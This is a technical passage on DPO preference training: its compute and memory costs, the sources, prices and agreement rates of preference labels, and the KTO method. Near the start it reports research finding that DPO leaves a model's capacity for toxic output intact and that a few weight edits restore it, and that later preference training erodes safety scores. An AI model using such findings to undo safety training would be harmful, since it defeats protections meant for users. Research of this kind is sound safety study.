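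In Olmo 3, DPO raised safety scores by only 0.5 points for the 32-billion-parameter model and 1.9 for the smaller one. Most of the later improvement came from reinforcement learning. DPO served many purposes in that pipeline, so this is weak evidence about what it could achieve if aimed at safety alone.

Even when DPO makes harmful answers rare, it may not remove the model's ability to produce them, and the theory gives no reason to expect that it would. Under the optimal policy at β = 0.1, lowering an answer's reward by 1 makes it about 22,000 times less likely relative to the other answers, but still possible. The same applies to PPO.

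In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues studied how DPO changes a small model, GPT-2 Medium, when it is trained to write less toxic text. They found that the weights which promote toxic words had hardly changed, and that the model had learned to avoid activating them. The researchers could bring the toxic output back by adjusting a few weights. This is evidence that DPO can teach a model to avoid a harmful behavior without removing its capacity for it, though larger models may differ, since GPT-2 Medium is tiny by current standards.

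Later preference training can also undo safe behavior, whichever method produced it. Tülu 2 scored 91.8 on safety after SFT. When Ivison and colleagues trained it with DPO on 20,465 pairs from Chatbot Arena, where volunteers vote for the answer they prefer, the score fell to 67.3. With a newer set of 34,269 pairs from the same site, it fell to 58.1. The researchers suggest that these volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. PPO on the first set lowered the score less, to 79.4.

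## How much computing power DPO needs

A DPO run needs enough graphics processor (GPU) memory to hold the models and the optimizer's records. The amount of arithmetic then determines how long the run takes.

### Memory for full training

Full training updates every weight in the model. Developers usually train mostly in 16-bit precision with the AdamW optimizer, which stores two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. This setup takes 16 bytes of memory per weight.

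| Item | Bytes per parameter | Total for 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 16 GB |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | 16 GB |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 32 GB |
| AdamW's two 32-bit averages | 8 | 64 GB |
| Total | 16 | 128 GB |

The 32-bit copy matters because DPO uses low learning rates. At a learning rate of 1e-6, AdamW typically changes a weight by about 0.000001 per step. The usual 16-bit format can only represent values about 0.0001 apart near 0.02, so rounding would erase the change to a weight of that size.

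DPO also needs memory for the reference model. Because this model never changes, it has no gradients or averages to store and takes only 2 bytes per parameter, or 16 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model. The next table compares the memory each method needs for a model of that size, excluding the memory used to process text.

| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
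| Generating text only | None | The model itself | 16 GB |
| SFT | Policy | None | 128 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference model | 144 GB |
| PPO with four models of equal size | Policy, value model | Reference model, reward model | 288 GB |

Many data-center GPUs have 80 GB of memory, so full DPO training of this model takes at least two of them. SFT also takes at least two, and DPO's reference model adds only an eighth to the memory SFT needs. PPO takes at least four, though it needs somewhat less memory if the reward model is smaller than the policy, as it was for InstructGPT.

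These totals depend on the setup. Dutulescu and colleagues used a version of AdamW that stores its averages in 8 bits instead of 32. This would reduce the policy's share from 128 GB to 80 GB in the setup above.

### Memory for the text

Training also requires memory for activations, the intermediate results that the network computes for each batch of text and uses again to calculate the gradients. Activations take up more memory as texts get longer, and DPO needs them for two answers per prompt.

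The output layer adds to this, because it computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary at every position. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, two texts of 2,048 tokens each produce about 524 million logits in total. These take up 1 GB as 16-bit numbers or 2 GB as 32-bit numbers, and their gradients take up the same amount again.

DPO doesn't need most of these logits if the prompt is long, since only the answer's tokens count towards the loss. In *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) computed logits only for the answers, which cut peak memory on each processor from 23.6 GB to 14.7 GB in their runs with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. The implicit rewards were exactly the same, so saving memory this way doesn't reduce quality.

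### Arithmetic per token

A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to process a token, because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Computing the gradients takes about 4N more. The policy therefore needs about 6N operations per token, and the reference model, which needs no gradients, needs about 2N. Each preference pair gives two texts, each made up of the prompt and one of the answers, and the two models together need about 8N operations for every token in both texts. This estimate leaves out some of the computation that relates distant tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text.

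This example assumes a 7-billion-parameter model, 209,000 preference pairs (the size of the dataset that Dutulescu and colleagues used), and an average of 600 tokens for a prompt and one answer together.

1. The run processes 209,000 × 2 × 600, or about 250 million tokens.
2. At 8 × 7 billion operations per token, that makes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations.
3. An H200 GPU can do just under 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. At 40% of that speed, the run takes about 10 GPU-hours.

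The assumed 40% utilization is close to what Ettinger and colleagues achieved when they pre-trained Olmo 3. They reached 43% with the 7-billion-parameter model and 41% with the 32-billion-parameter model.

The run that Dutulescu and colleagues measured took about 40 GPU-hours on H200s, four times the estimate. They report neither the average text length nor the utilization, so the cause is uncertain, but padding could explain much of the gap. Programs often pad shorter texts with blank tokens so that every text in a batch has the same length. If theirs had padded every text to the 2,048-token limit, the estimate would rise to 34 GPU-hours.

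Low utilization could also explain it. With 600-token texts and no padding, 40 GPU-hours would mean the GPUs ran at 10% of their top speed. High utilization is easier in pre-training because every sequence has the same length and large projects put a lot of work into optimizing the software. Someone budgeting for a DPO run should therefore allow for several times the calculated GPU time.

### Ways to save, and what they cost

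**Precomputing the reference log-probabilities.** In ordinary DPO, the reference model and the pairs stay the same, so the reference log-probability of each answer stays the same too. A developer can compute these numbers once, save them and unload the reference model before training. The numbers for 209,000 pairs take up less than 2 MB, and unloading an 8-billion-parameter reference model frees 16 GB of memory. Every later pass through the data also needs a quarter less arithmetic, including passes in other runs with different settings. In iterative DPO, the answers and the reference model change every round, so the developer has to recompute the numbers each time.

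**LoRA** adds weights, called an adapter, to the frozen model. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the adapter is the product of a 4,096 × 64 matrix and a 64 × 4,096 matrix, where 64 is the adapter's rank. The two small matrices have about 524,000 weights in total, compared with 16.8 million in the original.

Only the adapter needs gradients and optimizer averages. Dutulescu and colleagues used an adapter of this rank with a 7-billion-parameter model, though only for the measurements behind their token weights. The adapter had about 160 million parameters, which need about 2.6 GB at 16 bytes each.

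LoRA suits DPO well because the frozen weights can also serve as the reference model. The program turns the adapter off to compute the reference log-probabilities and on to compute the policy's, so it doesn't need a second copy of the model. If an earlier SFT stage also used an adapter, the developer has to merge that adapter into the weights before DPO, or the reference will be the model from before SFT.

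LoRA saves less time than memory. The program skips the gradients of the frozen weights, which cuts the policy's arithmetic from about 6N to 4N per token, but it still has to run the whole network. The total falls by about a quarter, from 8N to 6N. LoRA also limits training to changes that fit the adapter's low-rank form.

Frozen weights need less precision than weights in training, so a developer can round them to 4 bits, or half a byte each. An 8-billion-parameter model then takes about 4 GB instead of 16 GB. The rounding introduces small errors into both the policy and the reference model, and it slows training because the program has to convert the weights back to a higher precision whenever it uses them.

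| Setup for an 8-billion-parameter policy | Approximate memory, before activations and logits |
|---|---|
| Full training, reference model in memory | 144 GB |
| Full training, precomputed reference log-probabilities | 128 GB |
| LoRA with 16-bit weights | 19 GB |
| LoRA with 4-bit weights | 7 GB |

The last setup can run on a gaming PC. Wu and colleagues used it to train models with up to 8 billion parameters on two RTX 5090s, consumer graphics cards with 32 GB of memory each, though they limited texts to 512 tokens.

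**Sharding** splits the weights, gradients and optimizer averages across several GPUs. With eight GPUs, the 144 GB comes to 18 GB each. The GPUs have to exchange weights and gradients constantly, so they need fast connections and may spend part of their time waiting. Sharding doesn't reduce the total memory, but it allows full training of models too large for a single GPU.

**Gradient checkpointing** stores only some of the activations and recomputes the rest when the gradients require them. This saves a lot of memory on long texts but adds roughly one more forward pass through the policy, which increases the computation for full DPO training by 25%, from 8N to about 10N operations per token.

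**Skipping parts of the computation.** Wu and colleagues tested three ways to do less work in each training step, and only one saved much time. That method computes the implicit rewards of both answers as usual but computes gradients for only one, picked at random. Doubling that gradient keeps the update correct on average, though individual updates become noisier.

| Model | Usual training time | Time with one gradient | Usual accuracy | Accuracy with one gradient |
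|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, first random seed | 188 min | 128 min | 58.33% | 58.08% |
| Qwen3-4B, second seed | 187 min | 131 min | 58.26% | 57.81% |
| Mistral-7B | 211 min | 142 min | 44.86% | 44.55% |

Training took 30% to 33% less time. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell in all three pairs of runs, by 0.25 to 0.45 points, but three pairs are too few to measure such a small drop precisely.

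Of the other two methods, one cut off the ends of answers and the other scored only a random sample of each answer's tokens. Each shortened training time by about 1%. Using all three methods together was barely faster than skipping gradients alone, and had the lowest average accuracy of any combination, 57.69%.

*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) describes COALA, a method that saves more computation by not training the language model. Instead, it trains a small network on top of the frozen model to predict which answer people prefer. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, COALA used about 18% as much computation as DPO. But because the language model's weights don't change, COALA is an alternative to DPO rather than a way to run DPO with less computation. Feng and Pilanci acknowledge that freezing the model can stop it from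 learning deeper changes.

### Does LoRA work as well as full training?

LoRA offers the largest memory saving on this list, but the evidence on how much it lowers quality is mostly indirect. Dutulescu and colleagues cite earlier work on PiSSA, a LoRA variant that initializes the adapter differently, in which training loss stayed close to that of full fine-tuning for ranks from 1 to 128 on several models. This suggests that even a small adapter can learn much of what full training learns. But a similar training loss doesn't guarantee equally good answers, especially in DPO, where the loss is a poor guide to quality.

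*Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA for all its preference training and ran full training once, as a check. A model trained with full SFT on 951 good answers scored 7.29 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that another model grades. A model trained with LoRA and KTO on those answers plus 920 bad ones scored 7.50. The two runs used different losses and different data, so comparing them doesn't show whether LoRA helped or hurt.

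A direct test would train the same model on the same pairs with LoRA and with full training, tuning the learning rate separately for each. Separate tuning matters because researchers use very different learning rates with LoRA. Wu and colleagues used 1e-6 in their main experiments, while Yao and colleagues used 5e-5. Without a conclusive test on a given task, LoRA is a reasonable first choice when memory is short, and full training is worth trying if the results disappoint.

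### Measured training runs

Published runs on models of 4 to 7 billion parameters took between 2 and 40 processor-hours.

| Source | Model | Pairs | Training | Processor-hours | Per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 10,000 | LoRA | 2.0 (A100) | 0.20 |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 36,264 | LoRA | 25 (Ascend 910B) | 0.69 |
| Wu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 36,264 | LoRA | 28 (Ascend 910B) | 0.78 |
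| Dutulescu and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B | 209,000 | Full | 40 (H200) | 0.19 |

GPU time per pair varies by a factor of four and doesn't rise consistently with model size. Hardware, text length and software evidently matter as much as model size does. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues assume for an H100, the longest of these runs would cost about $80.

A DPO run that takes little compute doesn't always improve the model. After the 2-hour run, Mistral-7B's score on MT-Bench had dropped from 7.41 to 7.08, and its score on the mathematics questions from 6.45 to 4.70. Its accuracy at following precise instructions rose from 52.7% to 54.9%. Yao and colleagues used one learning rate for every method they compared, so DPO might have done better with a learning rate tuned for it.

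### Tuning, evaluation and new answers

Developers usually need several runs to find good settings, and each run adds to the cost. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each loss. Testing 24 such combinations in 40-hour runs would take 960 GPU-hours and cost about $1,900. Testing on a smaller model or part of the data costs less, but the best settings may not carry over to the full run.

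Ettinger and colleagues tried several learning rates for DPO on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, using 64 GPUs for each. The search took about 18 hours of computing, spread over several days because of cluster problems. One job running for all 18 hours would use 1,152 GPU-hours, or about $2,300. They don't say how many jobs they ran, but if they ran four at a time, as in their SFT stage, the total would be about 4,600 GPU-hours.

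The whole project took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. Four DPO jobs would account for about 0.3% of that cost. The search for an SFT learning rate used far more compute, with four jobs each running on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or about 37,000 GPU-hours in total.

Developers also need computing power to evaluate the results. Over-optimization barely shows in DPO's loss, so they have to generate answers from several versions of the model and judge them. This takes a lot of computing power for reasoning models, which write at length before they answer. Partly for this reason, Ettinger and colleagues report that evaluation used a larger share of computing power in post-training than in pre-training. After the SFT runs alone, they spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and checking models.

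Generating new answers for the preference pairs can take more computing time than the training itself. Yao and colleagues had Mistral-7B write 54,236 answers, which took 6.4 A100-hours. Scoring them with another model took 6.8 hours. They kept only the 1,871 clearest examples, and training on those took 0.6 hours. At the same rates, writing and scoring two answers for each of 10,000 prompts would take about 5 A100-hours, compared with 2 for DPO training. Developers who use an existing dataset skip this step but give up the advantages of on-policy pairs.

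### Compared with the alternatives

Whether DPO needs "substantial" compute depends on the alternative. It does compared with prompting, which needs no training and only enough memory to run the model. A developer can also test a new prompt within minutes.

But a long instruction adds a little computation to every request. A 7-billion-parameter model needs about 7 × 10¹² operations to read a 500-token instruction. By the earlier estimate, training on 209,000 pairs takes as many operations as reading that instruction 2 million times. If DPO makes the instruction unnecessary, a heavily used service could eventually save as much computation as the training used. Many services store and reuse the results of reading the instruction, and they would need many more requests to save that much.

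DPO needs only slightly more memory than SFT but noticeably more computation. SFT on the chosen answers takes 6N operations per token for one text per prompt, while DPO takes 8N for each of two texts, about 2.7 times as many in total. Measured ratios vary widely around this figure. In Feng and Pilanci's experiments, DPO used 3.6 to 3.7 times as much computation as SFT for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but only about twice as much for two much smaller models. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, DPO took 1.3 times as many GPU-hours as SFT. DPO usually follows SFT, so its computation is usually added to that of SFT.

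DPO needs less computing power than PPO, although the number of operations alone suggests a modest difference. For each token of an answer, PPO needs about 2N operations to generate it, 6N each to train the policy and the value model, and 2N each to run the reference and reward models. That makes 18N for one answer, compared with 16N for the two answers in a DPO pair. Training the reward model beforehand takes another 12N for each pair. If PPO uses as many prompts as there are pairs and goes over each answer once, it therefore needs nearly twice as many operations as DPO.

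In practice, generating text is slower than you would expect from these numbers. The model generates one token at a time, and the GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory for each one, so much of the GPU's computing capacity goes unused unless the model generates many answers at once.

Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026), in *TUR-DPO*, compared DPO with PPO on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, using models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. To reach a 65% win rate, DPO took 48 A100-hours and PPO took 67, about 40% more. Two of their ten PPO runs crashed or needed a manual restart, which adds to the computing power PPO needs in practice.

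The ratio is more useful than the reported hours, which are inconsistent with the rest of the paper. Abas and colleagues also report that DPO needed 3.6 billion tokens to reach the same win rate. At 8N operations per token, processing that many tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 180 A100-hours, even at the GPU's top speed.

Yao and colleagues found a larger gap with REINFORCE++, a reinforcement learning method that has no value model. It took 6.5 A100-hours on 10,000 prompts, including 2.5 for scoring, while DPO took 2.0 A100-hours on 10,000 pairs. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models can take far more compute. The extra training that turned Olmo 3 into Olmo 3.1 ran for 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours, roughly 25 times the estimate for four DPO jobs. This training raised the model's average score by 2.9 points, while DPO raised it by 2.0.

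DPO needs very little computing power compared with pre-training. Ettinger and colleagues pre-trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 5.9 trillion tokens. Each GPU processed 7,700 tokens per second, so pre-training took about 214,000 GPU-hours. Dutulescu and colleagues started from a fine-tuned version of the same model, and their 40-hour DPO run used less than one five-thousandth of that GPU time.

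Large models can still need more hardware than a user has. With 70 billion parameters, the policy and reference model need 1,260 GB for full training, which takes at least sixteen 80 GB GPUs before counting the memory for processing text. With LoRA and 4-bit weights, the frozen model takes up 35 GB, so one 80 GB GPU may be enough if the texts are short.

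## Where preference pairs come from and what they cost

Dutulescu and colleagues' 40-hour DPO run used about $80 of GPU time. Paying people to label its 209,000 pairs would have cost about $63,000, even at a 2023 crowdworker rate of $0.30 per pair. An AI judge could label them for about $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, depending on the model.

### How to make a preference pair

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps NVIDIA took to collect 40,476 human-labelled pairs. Few developers publish this much detail about human labelling.

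1. Choose prompts. NVIDIA took them from ShareGPT and WildChat-1M, two collections of real conversations with chatbots, and sampled across topics, languages and levels of difficulty.
2. Sample answers. Two different models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt. NVIDIA then removed items with potentially unsafe content.
3. Compare the answers. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-point scale, from the first answer being much better to the second being much better. They could also reject both answers as invalid. They explained each choice in a sentence or two, and they could search the web but not use a language model.
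4. Check the labels. NVIDIA dropped a pair if any labeller had rejected both answers. Otherwise it kept the three labels closest to each other and averaged them, unless even those differed by more than two points, in which case it dropped the pair. Some averages rounded to a tie, and NVIDIA left those pairs out of training.

Developers also need to check the prompts against the tests they plan to use, since a model trained on a test question may score well without becoming more capable. This is a risk with public data. Wang and colleagues list TruthfulQA, a common test of truthfulness, among the sources of prompts for preference datasets from 2023. Yao and colleagues combined 15,000 prompts from two public datasets, removed duplicates to leave 14,272, and held back 5% for validation. None of their prompts appeared among the 805 instructions in one of their main tests.

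HelpSteer3's pairs are off-policy for most developers, and getting on-policy pairs instead means paying for new labels.

### Human comparisons

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, with about 170,000 dialogues, is one of the oldest large sources of preference pairs. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies. Wang and colleagues consider its quality low by later standards, because the models were weak, the prompts were simple and the checks on labellers were limited.

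The Reddit summary comparisons come from OpenAI, whose labellers chose between summaries of the same post. A version that researchers used for training in 2026 has 92,900 pairs.

HelpSteer3 has fewer pairs but covers more kinds of work. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions labelled it. They needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and software engineering experience to judge code. About a fifth of the pairs are in languages other than English.

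Developers can also build preference pairs from votes on public websites. If two people answer the same question on a forum, a developer can treat the answer with more votes as the chosen one. Ivison and colleagues used 500,000 such pairs from StackExchange. These pairs need no new labelling, but people vote for many reasons, and an answer posted early has more time to collect votes.

Companies that want new human labels usually hire a vendor. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one. The vendor delivers data in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer often has to discard much of the early data while the two sides refine the instructions. Buyers may have to book labellers for mathematics or programming weeks ahead. Standard contracts often forbid publishing the data, which helps explain why so little of it is public.

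### AI judges

UltraFeedback used GPT-4 instead of human labellers to give each answer separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. A developer can average these scores, take the best answer to each prompt as the chosen one, and pick the rejected one at random from the rest. Ivison and colleagues used a version with 60,908 pairs. Nectar, with 180,099 pairs, also used GPT-4. The Allen Institute for AI later used a similar method for its Tülu 3 models, with GPT-4o as the judge and some answers from the model being trained.

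AI judges need instructions, as human labellers do. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the developers gave language models nearly the same guidelines they gave human labellers, and up to eight examples of labelled pairs.

In *Lecture 7*, Lambert says the shift to AI-made data happened because it was cheaper and faster to produce, and that it worked only once GPT-4-class models arrived. However, GPT-4 as a labeller tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to write like it, and OpenAI's terms can restrict commercial use of data that its models labelled. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, even though they had the strongest models.

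The Manning edition of Lambert's book gives the rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, and AI labels the reverse. Collecting more labels can average out noise but can't correct a bias that the judge repeats on every pair.

Developers can also combine human and AI labels. In *RLTHF* (2025), an AI model labels every pair, and people correct a small share where its labels are likely to be wrong. On the Helpful and Harmless data, GPT-4o's labels were at first 2.6 points more accurate than those of the cheaper GPT-4o mini. After people had labelled 10% of the pairs, the difference fell to 0.4 points.

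### Pairs that need no judge

A program can label some pairs, such as a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem. For precise instructions, a developer can ask a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", then ask for the poem without that condition. The first poem becomes the chosen answer and the second the rejected one, both paired with the full instruction as the prompt. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that such pairs can work better than judgments of general quality in these narrow areas. Some developers also skip judging by assuming that a strong model's answer is better than a weak model's.

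### Feedback from product users

A chatbot sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. The user's choice produces a preference pair directly, but it may mean little if the answers are almost the same, as in a ChatGPT comparison that Lambert reproduces.

A thumbs up or down is more common, but it applies to only one answer. Google Cloud's *Prepare preference tuning data for Gemini models* lists such feedback as a source of preference data, but its format requires one preferred and one dispreferred answer to every prompt. To turn a thumbs down into a pair, the developer has to generate a second answer and check whether it is better.

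### What labels cost

Three studies give prices for labelling preference pairs with both people and AI. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers $3,000 to label about 10,000 pairs, at a median of $21 an hour, which works out at about 51 seconds per pair. At that speed, one person working full-time would need about 2,900 hours, or roughly a year and a half, to label 200,000 pairs.

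*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates the price of human labeling from Google Cloud's rate of $0.11 per 50 words. *HRLAIF* (2024) prices three human labels on each pair at 6.3 yuan. It gives 0.32 yuan as the price for GPT-3.5 Turbo to judge nine answers to a prompt, which make 36 pairs. The table converts the yuan prices at 7.2 yuan to the dollar.

The last row is an estimate based on work by Yao and colleagues, who used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to score 54,236 answers in 6.8 A100-hours. The estimate assumes $2 per GPU-hour and two scored answers per pair.

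| Source and date | Who labels | Price per pair | 10,000 pairs | 200,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues, May 2023 | One person | $0.30 | $3,000 | $60,000 |
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, September 2023 | One person | $0.67 | $6,700 | $134,000 |
| *HRLAIF*, March 2024 | Three people | $0.88 | $8,800 | $176,000 |
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, September 2023 | AI | $0.06 | $600 | $12,000 |
| Dubois and colleagues, May 2023 | AI | $0.006 | $60 | $1,200 |
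| *HRLAIF*, March 2024 | AI, nine answers per prompt | $0.0012 | $12 | $240 |
| Yao and colleagues, July 2026 | AI on the developer's own GPUs | $0.0005 | $5 | $100 |

These prices cover labelling only, not the GPU time for generating answers.

More recent human prices come from other labelling tasks, so they are only a rough guide. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) had people and GPT-5.2 mark hate speech in TikTok comments, which are much shorter than a pair of chatbot answers. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) had three crowdworkers label the opinions in each text, and estimated AI prices by allowing about 10,000 tokens per text. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. Each label nominally cost $0.41, but the researchers discarded the work of many people they had paid, so each usable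 label cost $0.93.

| Source and date | Who labels | Price per item | 10,000 items | 200,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, April 2026 | People | $0.083 | $830 | $16,600 |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, April 2026 | GPT-5.2 | $0.001 | $10 | $200 |
| *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, May 2026 | Three people | $0.55 (£0.41) | $5,500 | $110,000 |
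| *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, May 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | $0.36 | $3,600 | $72,000 |
| *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, May 2026 | Self-hosted AI | At most $0.0025 | $25 | $500 |
| *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, November 2026 | People, usable labels only | $0.933 | $9,330 | $186,700 |

An AI label usually costs a tenth as much as a human label, or much less, but a label from the most expensive models can cost nearly as much as one from a crowdworker.

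Human labeling costs much more for long texts. An average HelpSteer3 item has 2,638 characters of conversation and two answers of 1,695 characters each, roughly 1,000 words in total. At $0.11 per 50 words, one label would cost $2.20 and three would cost $6.60. With three labels per pair, 10,000 pairs would cost $66,000 and 200,000 would cost $1.3 million, before any extra pay for specialists. Having an AI model label 10,000 pairs and people relabel a tenth of them would cost much less, about $1,270 at the prices in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*.

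### How often labellers agree

Rafailov and colleagues measured agreement in their study of Reddit summaries. In two of the comparisons, two people judged each pair, so random choices would agree about 50% of the time. The table also includes two other studies. *TaP* (2025) had three PhD students label answers to Chinese prompts.

| Comparison | Two people agree | AI judge and person agree |
|---|---|---|
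| DPO's summaries against PPO's best | 65% | 67% |
| PPO's summaries at a high temperature against its best | 87% | 85% |
| General instructions (Dubois and colleagues) | 66% | 65% |
| Chinese instructions (*TaP*) | Nearly 80% | About 80% to 90% |

The same group of volunteers judged both comparisons, so the difference between 65% and 87% agreement probably comes from the summaries. DPO's summaries were close in quality to PPO's best ones, while PPO's summaries at a high temperature were clearly worse. An agreement rate therefore depends on how hard the pairs are to judge as well as how careful the labellers are.

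In three of the four rows, an AI judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. But a judge could do better. If every pair in the first row was equally difficult, 65% agreement between people means that about 77% of them would prefer the more popular summary in each pair. A judge that always picked that summary would agree with a person about 77% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-4.

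*TaP* also found that AI judges agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. This fits the rule of thumb about low noise, but the agreement could also come from a bias the judges share.

Other studies use weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when labellers agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It gives more weight to large disagreements than to small ones. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports low values of 0.27 and 0.39 for two datasets of human preferences. HelpSteer3's value is 0.89, but Wang and colleagues calculated it after removing outlying labels and disputed pairs.

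In *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after the vendor removed unreliable labellers and NVIDIA kept only the three closest ratings. Further filtering raised it to 0.79. Keeping only the closest labels can create agreement by itself. If five people choose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three always make the same choice, so the three closest labels always agree. The effect is weaker on NVIDIA's wider scale, but a high kappa after filtering is still weak evidence of how often people agreed before it.

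### Disagreement and the single score

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as noise even when people want different things. Suppose 60% of users prefer short answers to a question and 40% prefer long ones. The short answer then scores 0.41 higher than the long one, and DPO shifts probability towards it for everyone. Unless the prompt contains information about the user, the language model can't learn to give each group the length it prefers.

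Lambert adds that people's preferences change over time and depend on how a comparison is presented. Each label also reduces judgments about honesty, tone, length and other qualities to one bit.

The labels also reflect who made them. The raters in Rafailov and colleagues' human study were 25 volunteers, all Stanford students, recent graduates or visitors, mostly in computer science. HelpSteer3's labellers were far more varied, but they followed NVIDIA's guidelines, such as checking whether code had enough comments, so their labels reflect NVIDIA's priorities as well as their own. Labellers from one vendor, Scale AI, often called one answer clearly better, while those from another, Translated, who judged the multilingual pairs, more often called it only slightly better. The vendors may account for this difference, but the prompts also differed.

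When an AI model judges the pairs, the labels reflect that model's preferences and how it interprets the instructions. Product feedback comes from users who choose to give it, and they may not represent all users.

### KTO: learning from single answers

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains on single answers marked good or bad, so it can use a thumbs up or down without a second answer. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. For each answer, the loss is

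good answer: λ_good × [1 − σ(β × (log [π(y | x) / πref(y | x)] − z))]

bad answer: λ_bad × [1 − σ(β × (z − log [π(y | x) / πref(y | x)]))]

The reference point z is an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Training lowers the loss by raising a good answer's log-ratio above z and pushing a bad answer's below it. If the policy changes a lot in every direction, z also rises, which cancels much of the gain.

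KTO estimates the KL divergence without generating new text, which would be slow. It matches each prompt in a batch with the answer to another prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched answers, and replaces a negative average with zero. The settings λ_good and λ_bad weight the good and bad answers. When there are ten bad answers for every good one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving each good answer 10 to 15 times the weight of a bad one.

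Suppose β is 0.1, z is 1 and both weights are 1. In the worked pair from earlier, the chosen answer's log-ratio was 2 and the rejected one's was −4, which gives KTO losses of 0.48 and 0.38. If both answers had instead become less likely, with log-ratios of −5 and −11, the losses would be 0.65 and 0.23. Because KTO scores each answer separately, its total rises from 0.85 to 0.88, while the DPO loss stays the same.

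KTO also produces almost no gradient for an answer labelled good if its log-ratio is far below z, whereas DPO gives the most weight to the pairs the model ranks most wrongly. This protects KTO from some labelling errors, but it can also stop the model from learning difficult examples that are labelled correctly.

### When KTO can replace pairs

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether KTO depends on having pairs. They discarded up to 90% of the good answers before training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and KTO still beat DPO trained on all the pairs. They also trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's answers to the dataset's in 60% of cases, compared with 65% for KTO. With only one answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72%, KTO still reached 63%. The margins of error were nearly four points, so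 KTO's lead over DPO in the one-answer test could be chance, but removing the pairs did little harm.

KTO's largest reported gain over DPO was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After training on UltraFeedback, accuracy was 40.0% with DPO, 53.5% with KTO, and 50.0% with KTO when it used one answer per prompt.

Later comparisons have been less favourable to KTO, which scored slightly below DPO in experiments by Li and by Dutulescu and colleagues. Yao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with DPO on 10,000 pairs and with KTO on 20,000 single answers. KTO scored higher on MT-Bench, 7.25 against 7.08, but lower at following precise instructions, 54.0% against 54.9%. They used the same learning rate for both methods, although Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually needs a learning rate 2 to 10 times higher than DPO's.

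Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when feedback already consists of good or bad marks, especially if one kind is much more common. For paired data, they expect DPO to do better if the labels are consistent and KTO to do better if they are noisy or contradictory. A developer with plenty of thumbs up and down can therefore try KTO before paying for comparisons. But their experiments mostly used existing preference datasets converted into single labels, so they don't test how well KTO works on feedback from real users, who may, for example, click only when an answer is very bad.

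## What makes preference data good enough for DPO

Whether cheap preference pairs are good enough for DPO depends on what "quality" means. A preference dataset can be good or bad in four ways:

- The chosen answers may be excellent or mediocre in themselves.
- The two answers in a pair may differ a lot or a little, and in ways that matter or in ways that don't.
- The labels may be accurate or often wrong.
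- The prompts may resemble what users will ask, or leave out much of it.

A dataset can do well on one measure, such as the quality of its chosen answers, and badly on another, such as the contrast between the two answers in each pair. For example, two solutions to a mathematics problem might both fail, one because it uses the wrong method and the other because it uses the right method but makes a slip at the end. If the second is marked as preferred, the label is correct and the contrast is useful, but the chosen answer is weak. A pair of excellent essays that make the same argument has a strong chosen answer but hardly any contrast.

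### The case for better chosen answers

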